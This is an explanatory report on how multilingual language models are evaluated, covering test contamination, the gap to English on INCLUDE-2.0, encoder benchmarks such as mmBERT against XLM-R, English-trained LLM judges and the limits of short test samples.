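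Prompting also adds choices that fine-tuning did not involve. A tester can put the instruction for a Thai question in Thai or in English. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) cites evidence that models do better with English prompts, along with the objection that an English prompt mixes up how well a model does the task with how well it understands the language. Testers must also choose how to read off the answer. Some compare the probabilities a model gives each possible answer, but these are not available for several commercial models. Others ask for the letter of the right answer, which partly tests whether the model follows instructions about format. These choices can affect scores more than the differences between models do, as the large effect of a new prompt on Llama-3.3-70B's Korean score showed.

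### Test questions in the training data

A model that was trained on a test's questions and answers can score well by remembering them, a problem researchers call contamination. This was a small concern with mBERT, which was trained on Wikipedia, but large models are trained on much of the web, where XTREME's datasets have been available for years.

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* combines three earlier studies of ten models, which found signs of contamination in nine models on PAWS-X and XQuAD and in seven on XNLI. One of the studies also found that models that had seen the English version of a test got inflated scores on its translations. On the XTREME datasets that were translated from English, such as XQuAD, a prompted model's Thai score may therefore partly reflect English answers it memorised.

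The audit adds two tests of seven recent models. In the first, another model paraphrases every question nine times. If the model under test does significantly better on the original wording than on the paraphrases, it has probably seen the original. In the second, the model under test has to pick the original from among copies with a few words changed. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Dataset | Cases flagged by the paraphrase test | Originals recognised in the quiz |
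|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 67.9% | 32.6% |
| MGSM (maths) | 45.5% | 30.9% |
| Global MMLU | 1.7% | 17.5% |
| INCLUDE (exam questions) | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| MILU (Indian languages) | 0.0% | 21.7% |

A "case" here is one model in one language. The paraphrase test uses a 5% significance level, so it should flag up to about 5% of cases even when a model has never seen the data. On the three newer datasets, it flags a smaller share than that.

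The high figure for PAWS-X may be partly an artefact. The right answer often depends on word order, so paraphrasing a question can damage it and lower the model's score for reasons unrelated to memory. The quiz does not have quite the same problem, and it also suggests memorization of PAWS-X.

Both tests work less well in under-represented languages, because each relies on a model to write the paraphrases or near-copies, and models write worse in those languages. A low rate in Amharic could therefore mean that the test failed to detect anything. The quiz results also depend on the wording. When the researchers showed models the same 100 maths questions under two dataset names, the recognition rate changed by one point for one model and by 23 for another.

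Developers published no contamination analysis with 20 of the 23 releases, and their analyses of the other three did not cover whether contamination had spread from one language to another.

### From XTREME's datasets to Global MMLU

The first multilingual tests of prompted models reused the old datasets. MEGA (2023) turned tasks such as XNLI and XQuAD into prompts for text-generating models. BUFFET, released the same year by Akari Asai and colleagues, measured how well a model performed in a new language when given only a few labelled examples. Both still compared one task across many languages, but neither could control what the models had learned beforehand.

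Developers have since moved to tests of knowledge. MMLU is an English multiple-choice exam covering school and university subjects, and *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) extended it to 42 languages, from French and German to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Cohere's page calls Global MMLU human-verified, but its text is a mixture of human and machine translation, according to a later benchmark paper that shares an author with *Global MMLU*. That paper also describes the questions as centred on the United States.

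Global MMLU leaves out most of what XTREME measured. It has no English training set, so no one can tell what a model transferred from which language. It also has no part-of-speech tagging, named entity recognition or sentence retrieval.

These are the average accuracies that Anthropic published in September 2026. MILU tests cultural and general knowledge in ten Indian languages and English.

| Model | Global MMLU, 42 languages | MILU, 11 languages |
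|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.0 | 93.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |

The averages are high, and the top models score so close together that the test can hardly separate them. XTREME's retrieval tasks had reached a similar point by 2021. Anthropic gives no separate figure for English or any other language, so the size of the gap between them is unknown. A model that scored 95 in 41 languages and 53 in the last one would also average 94.0.

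### The gap to English in 2026

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) gives a better view of the gap. It contains more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, taken from school exams, professional certificates and regional licensing tests such as driving tests. GPT-5.5 translated every question into English, so each model could answer it in both languages. The table gives some of the models' accuracy, averaged over languages. Questions with the same answer everywhere, such as those in mathematics or physics, have their own columns.

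| Model | All questions: original | All questions: English | Same answer everywhere: original | Same answer everywhere: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7 | 71.2 | 81.1 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5 | 71.3 | 78.7 | 76.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5 | 70.2 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.3 | 64.7 | 70.9 | 72.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 58.6 | 62.0 | 64.3 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.5 | 59.2 | 56.7 | 66.8 |
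| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 47.8 | 36.4 | 53.6 |

The three commercial models scored 4.3 to 8.5 points higher in the original language than in English. Most open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did better in English. Mistral 7B scored 12 points lower in the original language than in English, on a test where guessing alone would score 25 points.

This does not mean that the best models now know other languages better than English. A physics question has the same answer in any language, so a model equally good in English and the original language should get equal scores in the last two columns. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 5.6 points higher in the original, so either the translations lost something or the model's training data included some of the exam papers in their original language. Claude Opus 4.7's difference of 1.0 looks more like equal ability in both. These scores are averages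 over all 91 languages, and the results for the weakest languages may be quite different.

XTREME's translated tests were originally written in English. Here the English questions are the translations, so the usual bias of translated tests puts English at a disadvantage.

The larger losses came on regional knowledge that few people elsewhere write about. The four commercial models that Romanou and colleagues tested were 14.5 points less accurate on questions about things like local cooking, folk practices and minor historical figures than on well-documented facts about the same regions, and the open-weight models were 14.4 points less accurate. A model that does badly in a language may therefore handle the language well enough but lack the local facts. GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into the two types and agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample, so the boundary between the types is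 blurred.

### Where the XTREME protocol survives

Researchers still use XTREME's original test for new encoders, which people choose when speed and cost matter. Marone, Weller and colleagues (*mmBERT*, 2025) pretrained an encoder on 3 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages. They compared it with XLM-R, which they considered still the best massively multilingual encoder six years after its release. The table gives scores for the base-size models.

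| Task | XLM-R | mmBERT |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| PAWS-X | 85.9 | 87.7 |
| XCOPA | 61.2 | 67.5 |
| XQuAD | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| MLQA | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| TyDiQA | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| WikiANN | 61.4 | 58.2 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 74.3 | 74.0 |
| Average | 70.4 | 72.8 |

Marone and colleagues added XCOPA from the second edition. They left out XTREME's retrieval tasks because newer retrieval tests exist. Their averages are therefore not comparable with the old ranking. mmBERT's lead of 2.4 points is probably not due to chance, since seed noise in the overall XTREME score is about 0.3. The lead comes entirely from the sentence-pair and question-answering tasks. Scores on the word-labelling tasks, which barely changed between mBERT and XLM-R in 2020, fell slightly. Marone and colleagues suspect the cause is their tokenizer, which does not mark the space before a word.

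Even here, the assumption that models are pretrained only on unlabelled text has weakened. That was true of mBERT, but mmBERT's pretraining text included about 19 billion tokens of instruction data, meaning tasks written out with their answers. This was less than 1% of the total.

XNLI is also still used to test decision models, which return a probability for each answer an application offers them. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 of these models. On XNLI they averaged 91.1% in English and scored 9.8 points lower in the other languages, almost as large a drop as XLM-R Large's in 2020. Part of that gap comes from XNLI's faulty translations.

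The models' confidence fell by only 4.0 points over the same questions. This matters for an application that acts on the model's answer when confidence is high and asks a person otherwise. In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) set the confidence threshold on English so that 5% of accepted answers would be wrong. On XNLI, the error rate among accepted answers was higher in other languages, even in German and French, for which Keung and colleagues had found English development data reliable.

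Šuppa and Kopčan also checked whether the best model in English is also the best in other languages. They compared models on nine sets of tests in 122 languages and picked the English winner of each set in hindsight. Another model significantly beat the English winner in about a quarter of the combinations of test and language. English results are a usable first guide for most languages, but they can be badly wrong. On Belebele, a reading test, the model Decision-1 came first in English but fell far behind Jev in Burmese.

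### Judges trained on English ratings

The closest descendant of the XTREME protocol is in a newer task, grading the output of language models. Developers often use another language model for this because paying people is slow and expensive. Most of the human ratings needed to train such a judge are in English, as are most of those needed to train reward models, whose grades developers use as a training signal.

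Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, trained judges on English ratings and tested them in other languages. The task was to decide whether an answer or a summary is faithful to its source text. First, a large model writes a list of questions for judging faithfulness, grouped under concepts such as accuracy or attribution. It then scores each text from 1 to 10 on every question. For a text x and a concept j with the set of questions Qⱼ, the method averages the scores zᵢ:

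sⱼ(x) = (1/|Qⱼ|) Σᵢ zᵢ(x).

A small neural network uses these averages to predict faithful or unfaithful. It is the only part trained on labeled data, all of which is in English. It resembles the classification layer on top of mBERT, but its input is a short list of human-readable scores instead of 768 numbers.

The table shows how well Qwen3-235B judges news summaries. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful and unfaithful texts, so guessing gives 50. The middle column shows the best score among six other judges in each language.

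| Language | Best other judge | Judge trained on English ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 79.5 | 85.5 |
| French | 76.6 | 82.4 |
| Amharic | 61.2 | 64.7 |
| Swahili | 77.7 | 79.0 |
| Arabic | 73.4 | 74.6 |
| Hindi | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| Thai | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| Burmese | 70.2 | 67.7 |

On a second dataset, which tests the judging of answers to questions, the English-trained judge scored highest in all four languages, averaging 81.6 against 78.1 for the best competitor. Across both datasets, Sheth and colleagues count 11 wins or ties in 12 results, which cover nine languages because French, Spanish and Hindi occur in both.

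The method's lead is clearest in French and Spanish, as expected for transfer from English, though the gain in Amharic is also solid. In Burmese, a simple instruction worked better than any of the more elaborate judges. Sheth and colleagues suggest the script or a lack of Burmese training text as possible causes. The competing judges mostly relied on prompting, so part of the method's lead may come from having any labels. That would still support transfer, because the labels were English.

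Their review of earlier work is less encouraging. It cites one study in which judges fine-tuned only on English did best, and another in which English-trained judges did not transfer consistently to distant or under-represented languages.

### Thin coverage and short tests

Prompted models are easy to test in many languages, and the number of benchmarks has grown quickly. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* covers 51 of them, with 219 languages in total. The ten languages with the most resources have tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 with the fewest typically have tests for one to three. Many languages appear in only one dataset, so researchers can't use a second one to check whether a score reflects contamination or bad translation. The paper gives the share of these languages as 36% but counts 48 of them, which would be 22%.

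Developers use few of the existing multilingual tests. They reported no multilingual results for eight of the 23 releases, and reported safety tests in several languages for only four.

Testing every model on every task and language is expensive, which tempts developers to run only a sample of the questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores and Rankings*, examined what this loses. They sorted the questions of eight multilingual benchmarks into up to 35 groups by the skill required. For each model, they found the three groups with the lowest scores on the full benchmark, and then checked whether a smaller test identified the same three. If W is the set of the three weakest groups and Ŵ the set that the short test picks out, the measure is

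recall = |W ∩ Ŵ| / 3.

A random 10% of the questions ranked the models almost the same as the full test did (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is identical), but identified only 41% of the weakest groups. tinyBenchmarks, which chooses questions more carefully, raised the correlation to 0.96 but still missed about one weak group in three.

A small sample of a benchmark can estimate the overall score much more precisely than the score on a single skill. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, 40 of which test one skill. A 10% sample contains about four questions on that skill. If the model would get half the questions right, its score on the skill has a standard error of about 25 points, which makes it almost worthless. The overall score is based on 1,000 questions and has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

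Liu and colleagues propose giving every group at least one question and estimating the remaining answers from how earlier models did on them. With 10% of the questions, this method found nine percentage points more of the weak groups than the best alternative, but its ranking was slightly less accurate. The groups depend on an automatic tagger that was right on 80% to 87.5% of hand-checked questions. Each group also combines all the languages, so a model that is weak at every skill in Burmese but strong in other languages could show no weak group. Liu and colleagues also report that their method does best at preserving differences between languages, although it does not select questions by language.
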